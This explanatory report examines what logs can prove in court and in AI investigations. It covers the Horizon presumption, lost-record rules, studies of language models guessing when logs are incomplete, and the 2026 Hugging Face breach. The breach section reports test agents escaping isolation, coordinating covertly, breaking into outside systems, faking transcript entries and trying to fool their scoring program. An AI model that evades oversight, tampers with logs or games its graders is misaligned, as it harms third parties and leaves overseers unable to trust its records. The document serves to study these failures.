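The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for evidence on whether to reform the presumption. A year later, members of the House of Lords proposed restoring section 69. The justice minister Baroness Levitt accepted that the presumption could be an "enormous obstacle for defendants", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. But she said that computer evidence now includes text messages, emails and medical records, and that requiring proof for all of it could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She saw a stronger case for a rule limited to convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence.

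Her objection applies less to the amendment that peers debated on 10 March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that the amendment would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Most text messages would presumably have been admitted unchallenged. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, added that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function.

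He had the impression that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, which left the presumption in place. The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026. New court rules could give defendants a better chance to challenge a system, but Parallel Parliament reports that Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could do that without proper access to it.

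According to EWI, the ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates but exclude evidence that a device only captures or records. That scope would fit the £140 withdrawal poorly, because Horizon's subtraction was correct and the error was in what it had recorded. US rule-makers have had similar trouble with scope, and in June 2026 they sent a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence back for revision, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

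A return to section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either. In a shoplifting case reported in 1993, the House of Lords held that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could testify that the tills were working. If a Post Office manager could have given the same kind of evidence about Horizon, prosecutors would have met their burden without anyone testing the system.

### Lost and destroyed records

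In Horizon, the parties disputed whether the records were right. Courts have separate rules for records that no longer exist. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and kept them. The goldsmith didn't produce the stones at trial, so the judge told the jury to value them as the finest that would fit the jewel. This is an *adverse inference*, in which a court assumes that missing evidence would have been unfavourable to the party responsible for its absence.

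Whether the assumption is likely to be true depends on why the evidence is missing, as with the earlier gap in the record of file copies. If a firm is much more likely to delete a harmful log than a helpful one, a deletion is evidence that the log was harmful. A disk failure is not evidence of this, and neither is a careless deletion by someone who never read the log, though the court can still blame the firm for the carelessness.

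Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), which US federal courts apply to lost electronic records in civil cases, follows this reasoning. A court works through these steps:

1. It asks whether the party had a duty to preserve the information because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable.
2. It asks whether the information was lost because that party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it.
3. It asks whether other evidence can restore or replace the information. If so, the rule provides no remedy.
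4. If the loss harmed the other side's case, it may order measures to cure that harm, but no more than necessary.
5. Only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information may it presume that the information was unfavourable, tell a jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against that party.

The office camera records over its footage every 30 days. If the dispute with Dana starts after three months, the manager had no duty to keep the footage and faces no penalty. If she threatens to sue in the second week and he forgets to stop the recorder, the court may, for example, let both sides tell the jury about the loss. If he watches the footage and then deletes it to keep it from her, the court may presume that it would have helped her, but that presumption is not a finding that the footage showed her at her desk.

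Before the current version of the rule took effect in 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference for negligence, reasoning that the careless party should bear the risk that the lost evidence was important. The committee that drafted the rule replied that information lost through negligence may have favoured either side, and that presuming it was unfavourable to the party that lost it could give the opponent a bigger advantage than the information would have.

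That is a good reply if an adverse inference is meant to estimate what the record contained, but a weaker one if it is meant to make people keep records. Intent is also hard to prove, because someone who deliberately destroys a log can avoid recording why. The rule protects careless record-keepers from false inferences, but it also protects some dishonest ones who appear careless.

### The argument from control

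The party that controls a log usually decides what it records and how long to keep it, and can test the system most easily. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that with Horizon, the burden of identifying the fault fell on the party without access to the system, while the Post Office, which had access through Fujitsu, had no similar responsibility to reveal what might be unreliable.

A calculation shows how the burden of doubt affects a firm's incentive to keep records. Suppose a detailed log costs the firm 1 a year, and each year there is a 2% chance of a dispute that would cost it 100 if it lost. The log would show who is right, and the firm is right 80% of the time. Without a log, the side that bears the doubt loses.

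| Who bears the doubt | Firm's expected yearly cost with a log | Without a log |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | 1.4 | 2 |
| The other side | 1.4 | 0 |

The firm will keep the log if it bears the doubt. If the other side bears the doubt, the firm saves money by keeping no log, even though it would be in the right in most disputes.

If the yearly chance of a dispute is only 0.5%, keeping the log costs 1.1 and going without it costs 0.5, so the firm won't keep one even if it bears the doubt. When a dispute arises, the firm will lose despite an 80% chance that it was in the right. Here the rule doesn't improve records, and mostly moves money to people who may have no valid claim. Some of them may sue because they know there is no record.

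Firms also lose records that they tried to keep. The Solicitors Journal mentions a fault in the English courts' own computer systems that lost or overwrote evidence, or made it appear lost. Putting the doubt on the record-keeper in every such case would penalise some firms for losses that reasonable care could not have prevented. Keeping everything is also expensive, because firms must pay to store the records and to search them when a dispute arises. A complete log of employees' movements or customers' messages also threatens their privacy, and European data protection law generally forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it.

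These objections count more against making the record-keeper lose whenever a record is missing than against requiring it to produce the records that exist. A court could require the party that controls a system to disclose its fault reports, records of remote changes and test results without shifting the burden of persuasion. In a criminal case, the prosecution would still have to prove guilt, and the defence would have records to examine. If a party refused to disclose them without a good reason, or had destroyed them to keep them from the other side, the case for an adverse inference would be much stronger.

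Disclosure can't help when the controller no longer has the records. Before Horizon, some branches used accounting software called Capture, and subpostmasters have challenged convictions from that period. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that when he first raised the matter, the Post Office had no information on Capture, so campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has since sent two convictions based on Capture to the Court of Appeal.

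The Post Office is opposing those appeals. According to Flinders in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, its chairman explained in May 2026 that it was unclear how far the prosecutions had relied on Capture and that there seemed to be other evidence against the defendants. The chair of the board that advises on compensation replied in June that the Post Office had a blatant conflict of interest. The Court of Appeal must decide whether the convictions are safe. If it can't establish what Capture contributed to them, the outcome may depend on whether it counts that uncertainty against the convictions or against the appellants.

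## Do language models notice when a log does not decide the question?

Logs of AI agents are often too long for a person to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes automated methods, including language models, for finding patterns across large numbers of transcripts. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that scans the logs of long agent tests, partly with ordinary programs and partly with a model, and writes a report for people to read. Security teams face the same problem. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a test for AI investigators built from 16.4 million log records, of which fewer than 0.07% belonged to an attack.

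People who rely on a model's report about a log will see little of the log themselves. If the log doesn't settle a question and the model guesses, they may mistake the guess for a finding. The model should instead *abstain*, meaning it should say that the evidence doesn't determine the answer.

### Device logs that stop early

Xue and colleagues tested whether models notice when a log does not decide the question, using the device logs described earlier. They generated 80 complete logs, cut each one off partway through, and asked the same four kinds of question as before, such as how many routes a device had accepted by a stated time. The instructions explained the rules, warned that the log might be cut short, and told the model to answer "UNDETERMINED" unless only one answer was possible.

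Using pairs of histories as before, the researchers showed that the visible log left 203 of the 320 questions undetermined. It settled 104, and the other 13 remained unclassified.

On those 203 questions, Qwen3-32B abstained 7 times. It answered the other 196, and 87 of its answers matched the hidden answer from the complete log. DeepSeek-V4-Flash abstained 21 times and matched the hidden answer 85 times. A model can get many of these questions right by assuming that nothing changed after the last visible entry.

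The few abstentions were a poor guide to whether the log settled a question. Qwen abstained on about 3% of the undetermined questions and 4% of the settled ones, and DeepSeek on 10% and 22%. An answer of "UNDETERMINED" from DeepSeek was therefore evidence that the log did settle the question, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.

The models may have struggled to work out what a missing ending implies, so a simpler test is useful. Xue and colleagues took 160 questions about complete logs and replaced the outcome of one command with the word "WITHHELD". When that outcome decided the answer, Qwen abstained only once and matched the hidden answer 72 times. When it made no difference, Qwen answered 112 questions correctly, compared with 111 when nothing was hidden, so the marker itself didn't confuse the model.

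The logs were short and artificial, and Xue and colleagues ran both models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on might help, but *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, even though their answers became more accurate.

### A citation without its record

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, used records more like those an investigator would receive. They started from saved runs in which AI agents did tasks such as paying bills at a simulated bank. Before each action, the agent was supposed to write a short explanation and list the inputs it was based on, using identifiers such as "in-3". From each of 64 runs, the researchers chose one action and one value that the agent had used in it, such as an account number. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the records and answered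 three questions:

- Does the value appear in the user's request?
- Which earlier records contain the value?
- Which of those records did the agent cite?

In one case, the agent opened a file containing a bill and then sent money to the account number on it. Its list of inputs for the payment contained only "in-3". The tool log shows that the account number appeared in the bill before the payment, which answers the second question. To answer the third, a reader also has to know what "in-3" refers to. The agent's software kept a table that matched each identifier to a record, and "in-3" was matched to the bill.

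The researchers first withheld the table. The remaining text was then consistent with the label referring either to the bill or to some other input, such as the user's request. Sonnet answered that the agent had cited the bill, and it gave the same answer when the researchers supplied the table. Both answers were correct, but the records Sonnet could see supported only the second.

The answer to the third question depended on the table in 28 of the 64 cases. In most of the others, either the agent had recorded no citations or none of the earlier records contained the value. Without the table, Sonnet abstained in 2 of the 28 cases and made an unsupported claim in 26; 22 of those claims were correct according to the full record. Luna abstained in 7 and made an unsupported claim in 21; 12 of those claims were correct.

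Sonnet identified every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases, so its problem was not that it couldn't find them. Checking its answer against the other model's would not have exposed the problem in 11 cases, because both gave the same correct but unsupported answer. Both models were working from the same incomplete records.

With the table restored, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases, and Luna in 21. The table contained only identifiers and record locations, so it added no text from the bill or the user. Changing the identifiers to random labels without restoring the table was less reliable. Sonnet still made 26 unsupported claims, although Luna's fell from 21 to 14.

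Even with the table restored, each model got the third question wrong 15 times across all 64 cases, sometimes by adding a record the agent hadn't cited and sometimes by abstaining when the answer was available. These models ran with reasoning switched off. Since the researchers removed the table themselves, the results don't show how often real logs lack one.

### Agreement and support

An evaluator can score a log reader's answer on both *agreement* and *support*. Agreement means that the answer matches the complete record. Support means that the visible evidence justifies the answer; if that evidence doesn't decide the question, only an abstention is supported. In the bill example, Sonnet's answer scores for agreement with or without the table, but scores for support only when the table is included.

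Agreement and support can change by very different amounts. When Yun and colleagues restored the table, Sonnet's agreement on the third question rose only from 46 to 49 of the 64 cases, while its support rose from 26 to 49. Most of the improvement came from cases in which Sonnet had previously guessed, or had been right by luck, and now had a record to support its answer. Someone who measured only agreement would have concluded that the table hardly mattered.

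Agreement with the correct answer can even make missing evidence look helpful. In the study by Xue and colleagues, Qwen matched the correct answer on 181 of the 320 questions when it saw part of the log and on 166 when it saw all of it. But it did better on the support score with the full log, scoring 52% compared with 29% for the partial log, counting only the questions that the researchers could classify.

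Support scores can also mislead if they count abstentions and definite answers together. Xue and colleagues wrote a program that abstained whenever a log lacked a marker showing that it was complete. On the cut-off logs, the program gave the justified response to 203 of the 307 classified questions, compared with 90 for Qwen and 98 for DeepSeek, but it answered none of the 104 questions that the log settled. Yun and colleagues therefore count supported definite answers, justified abstentions and unsupported claims separately.

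One could object that guessing is sometimes sensible. Sonnet's unsupported claims were right 85% of the time, which would meet the balance of probabilities. Xue and colleagues accept that some users may prefer a good guess to an abstention, but say that this calls for a stated cost of error. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses a fixed penalty. On the questions that the evidence left undetermined, the four readers would score as follows:

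| Reader | Right guesses | Wrong guesses | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 87 | 109 | 87 | −22 | −2,093 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 97 | 85 | −12 | −1,855 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12 | 9 | 12 | 3 | −168 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 4 | 22 | 18 | −58 |

A reader that always abstained would score zero in every column. With no penalty for wrong guesses, guessing can never score worse than abstaining, so a test scored only on agreement rewards guessing. With a penalty of 1, Sonnet still does better by guessing than by always abstaining. With a penalty of 20, which might suit a decision to dismiss someone, all four readers would have scored higher by always abstaining.

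The researchers could calculate the 85% only because they had the full record. An investigator with a new case sees one confident answer and can't tell whether it is a guess. The answer also isn't *sensitive* in the sense used for legal evidence. If "in-3" had referred to a different input, Sonnet would have read the same text and would probably still have named the bill. Sonnet could have avoided the problem by reporting that the bill was the likely source but that no record confirmed it.

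### Stronger models

More capable models don't reliably abstain either, but they can do much better when the answer format lets them abstain. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested agents running models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. They then removed the data needed to answer each question, for example by deleting the relevant gene from every file, and ran the agents again.

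In 35% of runs across three Claude models, the agent stated that the data could not decide the question, but in 84% of those runs it still gave the original answer. One agent reported that a gene called PECAM1 was missing from the data, then chose it anyway as "the only option left". *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) also describes models recognising that information is missing but answering anyway, and reports that leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information.

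The gene questions originally had no option for abstaining. When Zhang and Li added one, the Claude models chose it in 57% of the runs with missing data and never when the data were intact. This is a large improvement, but Opus 5.5, the strongest of them, still gave a definite answer in 41% of the runs with missing data. The lack of an option can't fully explain why models answer without enough data, because Xue and colleagues' models did so despite having the option and clear instructions to use it.

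Prior knowledge seems to be another part of the explanation. The Claude models answered 83% of the gene questions correctly without seeing any data. In a related test, the researchers edited the data to support a different answer. On ten questions that named genes, the models followed the edited data in 58% of runs, and in 93% after the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. A model is unlikely to have seen the events in a new agent log in training, but it may have strong expectations about what agents usually do, and it could use these to fill gaps in the log in a similar way.

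Models may be more likely to guess when the evidence is related but inadequate than when it is irrelevant. *CLADE* (2026) tested small models on questions with and without a page of text. Compared with no page, a page with no information about the answer raised the abstention rate by 28.5 percentage points, while a page that gave only the answer's general category raised it by 14.7 points. A partial log is often like the page with the category, because it has many entries about the right device or account but not the one that would settle the question.

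Some of the newest models make the opposite mistake and abstain when the log does decide the question. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on changes in land use over four decades of satellite images, and accepted "insufficient evidence" as an answer to every question. It ran each model 36 times on questions that the images could not settle. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of these runs, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only 5. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8% of its runs on answerable questions that required it to recognise something in the images, usually without looking at an image. On a subset of questions that needed a map, it abstained in 58.5% of runs and was right in 98% of the rest, while GPT-6 Sol abstained in 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of the rest. Neither model is better for every purpose, but an investigator who gets "insufficient evidence" from Astra should check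 whether it looked at the images.

The gene data and satellite images were not logs of AI agents. Wang and colleagues used logs, which they generated from published reports of real attacks, but they studied a different failure, in which models found evidence and did not cite it. On average, eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra, retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attackers' actions that the logs could establish, but cited enough in their reports to establish only 25%. Establishing an action often took several records, such as one showing that process 412 created a file and another showing which program process 412 was. A model that retrieved both records but cited only one left out part of the evidence for its claim.

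### Checking the readers

A second model could check the first one's findings. Xue and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had done badly as a reader. They wrote 1,920 test answers and asked it to judge them. For some, it had to say both whether the answer was correct and whether the visible log justified it. It judged 1,908 (99.38%) correctly. In two of its 12 errors, it accepted a definite answer even though the deciding outcome was missing from the visible log.

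This suggests that a model may be better at recognising an unsupported answer than at avoiding one. But the judge, unlike the reader, could reason briefly, and the judge was tested on logs that explicitly marked where the outcome was missing. On a smaller set of 384 answers, the judge got 382 right with reasoning and 343 with reasoning off and a tighter output limit.

A model judging an analysis also has to know to check whether the data support it. Zhang and Li gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original correct answers and asked it to grade the gene analyses, without telling it that they had edited the data. An analysis that followed the edited data had a 12% chance of scoring higher than one that ignored them. When Zhang and Li added to the instructions that matching the expected answer was not enough, the chance rose to 83%.

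Model judges can also report failures that the evidence doesn't support. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a model was given only a customer's request and an AI support agent's final reply, and was asked to decide whether the agent had done something wrong. Its instructions stated that being unable to see the agent's steps was not evidence of a failure, but it still had a false-alarm rate of 33%.

For questions with explicit rules, an ordinary program may work better than a language model. Xue and colleagues wrote a program that gave the justified response to every question they had classified, and Yun and colleagues' program did so in all 64 banking cases. Both programs apply the rules that the researchers used to define the right responses, so their perfect scores mainly show that these tasks didn't require a language model. Such programs can't interpret a vague instruction or an agent's free-text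 explanation, and those are the tasks where people most need a model's help.

A program also needs a way to abstain, like the third verdict in Gao's system. In 30 completed runs, the system found that the agent had met its obligations in 23 and broken them in 2. It left the other 5 unresolved because the agent had never received a reply it needed to establish what the user wanted. A simpler check, based only on whether the agent had reached its goal, recorded all 5 as failures.

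## What did logs settle in the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's models had breached three organisations. The Hugging Face attack left a very large record, including more than a thousand transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. Investigators used this record to work out how many agents took part, what they accessed, when OpenAI knew, and why the agents did it, though some of their answers are much firmer than others.

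### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 July they began passing messages to each other through an internal store of software packages, and they also reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

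Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company didn't know then who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gave an outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The main findings rest on different records:

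| Question | Main record | Who held it | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | Transcripts and messages | OpenAI | None for the total |
| What did they access? | Logs recovered after the break-in | Hugging Face | OpenAI's transcripts and saved files |
| When did OpenAI know? | Alerts and staff responses | OpenAI | Only for its contacts with Hugging Face |
| Why did they attack? | Reasoning traces | OpenAI | None |

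### Counting the agents

Hugging Face's technical timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". The company reconstructed them from logs that the attacker had left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Such a list doesn't settle how many agents there were, because either one fast agent or hundreds using the same stolen access keys could produce it.

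OpenAI's transcripts can be used to count the agents involved because each one covers a single agent's run. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of these took part in the attack. A text search for the board's address found 1,196 transcripts, close to their figure for agents using the board. To identify those that took part in the attack, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and flagged signs of it, including preparatory steps such as looking for exposed Hugging Face access keys. A narrower definition of taking part would give a smaller number.

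The investigators also had to find out how many relevant transcripts they were missing. At first, OpenAI gave them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They sampled 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent for only three of those. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. From a larger sample, OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

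OpenAI then provided a much larger set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author, and failed to trace one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because the 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts just below 95%.

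This check for completeness works only for agents that wrote on the board. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services and through Hugging Face itself, and an agent that used only those channels would not appear in the sample. The investigators think these channels carried a small minority of the messages.

The count also depends on matching names to agents correctly. The agents signed their messages with names they had chosen, and at first the investigators weren't sure that each name always meant the same agent. They mistook "PHASEONE", part of one agent's name, for a phase in a project. Once they had enough transcripts to trace almost any message to its author, they became more confident that the names were consistent. There were still exceptions, such as an agent that posted under another's name by mistake. Some agents later began to sign messages cryptographically.

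### Altered transcripts

Some of the transcripts contain false entries. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had arranged for a different command to run instead. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. They expect the true figure to be somewhat higher because their search missed several cases they found in other ways. A hash chain would not have caught these substitutions, because the entries were already false when they were recorded.

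All the substitutions the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators can't exclude better ones, since a successful substitution might leave nothing visible in the transcript. They argue that if agents had managed to hide large parts of their activity, there would probably also be some half-successful attempts, and the investigators found none. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents' skill improved gradually enough to leave such attempts. In under two days, the agents went from adding text to a command's result to replacing the whole command.

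OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their logs, but says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues say the substitutions altered the transcripts they read. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a different log from the one Wijk and colleagues read, but neither report establishes that they do.

Agents may also have changed the messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By 19 July, they had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. The investigators saw several failed attempts to do this before 14 July. They think it unlikely that agents succeeded later, but they cannot rule it out because they had no transcripts from the later break-in.

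### What the agents reached

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several access keys, and said it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers. According to a later account in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, along with some operational records of search queries. OpenAI adds that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

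Two companies with separate records concluded that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Until 20 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose. OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked its own internal systems, but had not connected this with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face access keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those keys after the break-in.

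The matching keys alone could have been a coincidence, because agents had found some Hugging Face keys in public, where an unrelated attacker could have found them too. But Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's internal package store and the same account on the outside service. An unrelated attacker would have been very unlikely to leave all three traces.

Modal, a cloud company, confirmed another part of the story. In a statement to Reuters quoted by Willison (2026), its chief technology officer said that a customer had left a sandbox open to anyone on the internet and that the agent had used it during the attack. He added that the attack did not compromise Modal's own platform.

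The accounts still differ in places. OpenAI says an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face keys on the morning of 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues say it found two. The investigators relied on the two companies for some technical details, so OpenAI's figure may be more accurate, but neither report explains the difference. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit to the public account softened a claim that the agents had taken answer keys. The revised account says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection with the tests.

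Claims about what the agents did not reach are harder to support. The statement that they accessed only five customer datasets is only as reliable as Hugging Face's records of access to all the others. Agents held high-level access to some of its systems for about two days, and the company says its reconstruction covers the actions it could recover. OpenAI likewise found "no evidence" that other programs on its network had run a file the agents planted there. Neither company has published an estimate of how often its records would have missed such an event.

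### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI's report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advises that there is no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Staff find that someone has gained administrator control of the package store, and take it offline |
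| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affects OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to stop ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |

When OpenAI knew depends on which fact is meant. More than six weeks before the attack, some of its staff knew that agents were communicating and getting around restrictions. Two weeks before the attack, its security staff had traced such behaviour to ExploitGym. According to its report, the company had no evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until nine days after the break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

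OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise that the message board existed or how significant it was. An alert log can't settle this, because the alerts would be the same whether a leader had read about the message board and decided that it didn't matter or had never been told about it. Emails, meeting notes or interviews might show which happened, but OpenAI has not published any, and its agreement with the outside investigators excluded its own response to the incident. The Axios article doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's account, because it draws on OpenAI's report.

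Only the contacts with Hugging Face have a second source, and even there the record has a small discrepancy. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's first enquiry under 16 July, a day earlier than the date in OpenAI's report.

OpenAI also claims that if its present system for monitoring reasoning traces had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI can partly test this claim by running the monitor on the saved transcripts. The test would show whether the monitor raises an alert, but not how staff would have responded. On 27 June, staff received an alert and let the run continue.

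### Two accounts of the motive

The first explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in late July, was that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym, and may not have regarded this as cheating. OpenAI's report also describes the agents as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

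The agents would have downloaded datasets about hacking tests with either motive, so Hugging Face's records don't show which one they had. The investigators had to look at what else the agents did and wrote.

Soon after the message board started, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They did not submit the calculated flags because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the flags would have passed. Agents that already had the answer had little reason to steal it, but a stolen solution might still have been useful as an example of an acceptable method. The agents' ability to calculate flags is therefore evidence against only the simplest version of the first explanation.

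The reasoning traces support the same conclusion, but less clearly. GPT-5.6 Sol classified 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scoring program in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89. When asked for each agent's main motive, it chose the scoring program for about 60 and solutions or other runs for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

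Agents often wrote in their traces that the attack was outside their task, which contradicts the suggestion that they saw nothing wrong. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent did so. As with any reasoning trace, these statements may not describe what caused the actions. But an agent that repeatedly writes that something is out of scope has at least represented it as out of scope.

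Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the tasks are like this. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks, and that these included 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The two figures seem to conflict, because if 30–40% of the tasks can't be completed, at least that many should never have had a correct answer. Some models may have obtained correct flags by other routes, since the score shows only whether an agent submitted the right flag.

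Anthropic also had to decide how far to trust its models' written reasoning, but it held the transcripts and could rerun the models from chosen points. The outside investigators couldn't rerun the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it left the investigators with only what the model had already written.

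### Access for outsiders

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke with nine researchers in some depth, and received transcripts with unedited reasoning traces. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.

The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had altered transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If they had stopped after the two days planned, they would have had a small set of transcripts that OpenAI had chosen and no good way to estimate what was missing. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

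OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, and limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from reasoning traces. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but readers can't check how much difference these decisions made.

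The investigators read only selected parts of the transcripts and left most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

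Several questions remained open even with this access. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Because the agents stopped, the investigators also can't say whether the agents would have fooled the scoring program or whether the attack would have gone further.

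### Searches of old logs

After the attack, OpenAI searched the records of millions of earlier runs. It found that an agent had first written an unexpected file to the package store on 20 April, and that another had left the first message there on 12 May. It also found that models had probed systems outside their task more often as training progressed. Nobody could have recovered this history from the final scores alone.

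Old logs are useful only if they survive. When OpenAI replaced the package store on 6 July, the messages on the old board disappeared from the live system. OpenAI says it preserved the old store's contents, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the replacement. They also estimate that technical resets, which removed recent activity from some transcripts, left them without 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

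Investigators also have to know what to look for. OpenAI says hindsight made it better at finding behaviour like that seen in the Hugging Face attack. Searching again with new questions may turn up incidents nobody recognised at the time, if the developer has kept the transcripts.

### Incidents nobody noticed

The attack on Hugging Face was hard to overlook because agents had overloaded OpenAI's package store a week earlier, and because Hugging Face, a technology company, detected the break-in and announced it. A single agent that quietly copied one file from a less watchful organisation might have triggered no alert and prompted no complaint.

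Known incidents are therefore a biased sample. Suppose agents cause 50 noisy incidents and 50 quiet ones, and people discover 90% of the noisy ones but only 10% of the quiet ones. They will know of 45 noisy incidents and five quiet ones. Someone who studied only these 50 would conclude that 90% of incidents are noisy, when the true share is half. She would also overestimate how often people can reconstruct what happened from logs, because she is less likely to hear about incidents that leave poor records.

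The number of known incidents is just as hard to interpret. A developer that keeps its transcripts and searches them will find more incidents than one that deletes them, even if its models behave better. Developers could estimate how much they miss by staging harmless incidents and counting how many their staff and monitors find. But that catch rate would apply only to the kinds of incident they thought to stage, and before May 2026 few people would have thought to stage one in which agents left each other notes in a store of software packages.

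## What must an AI log contain to support a legal or safety finding?

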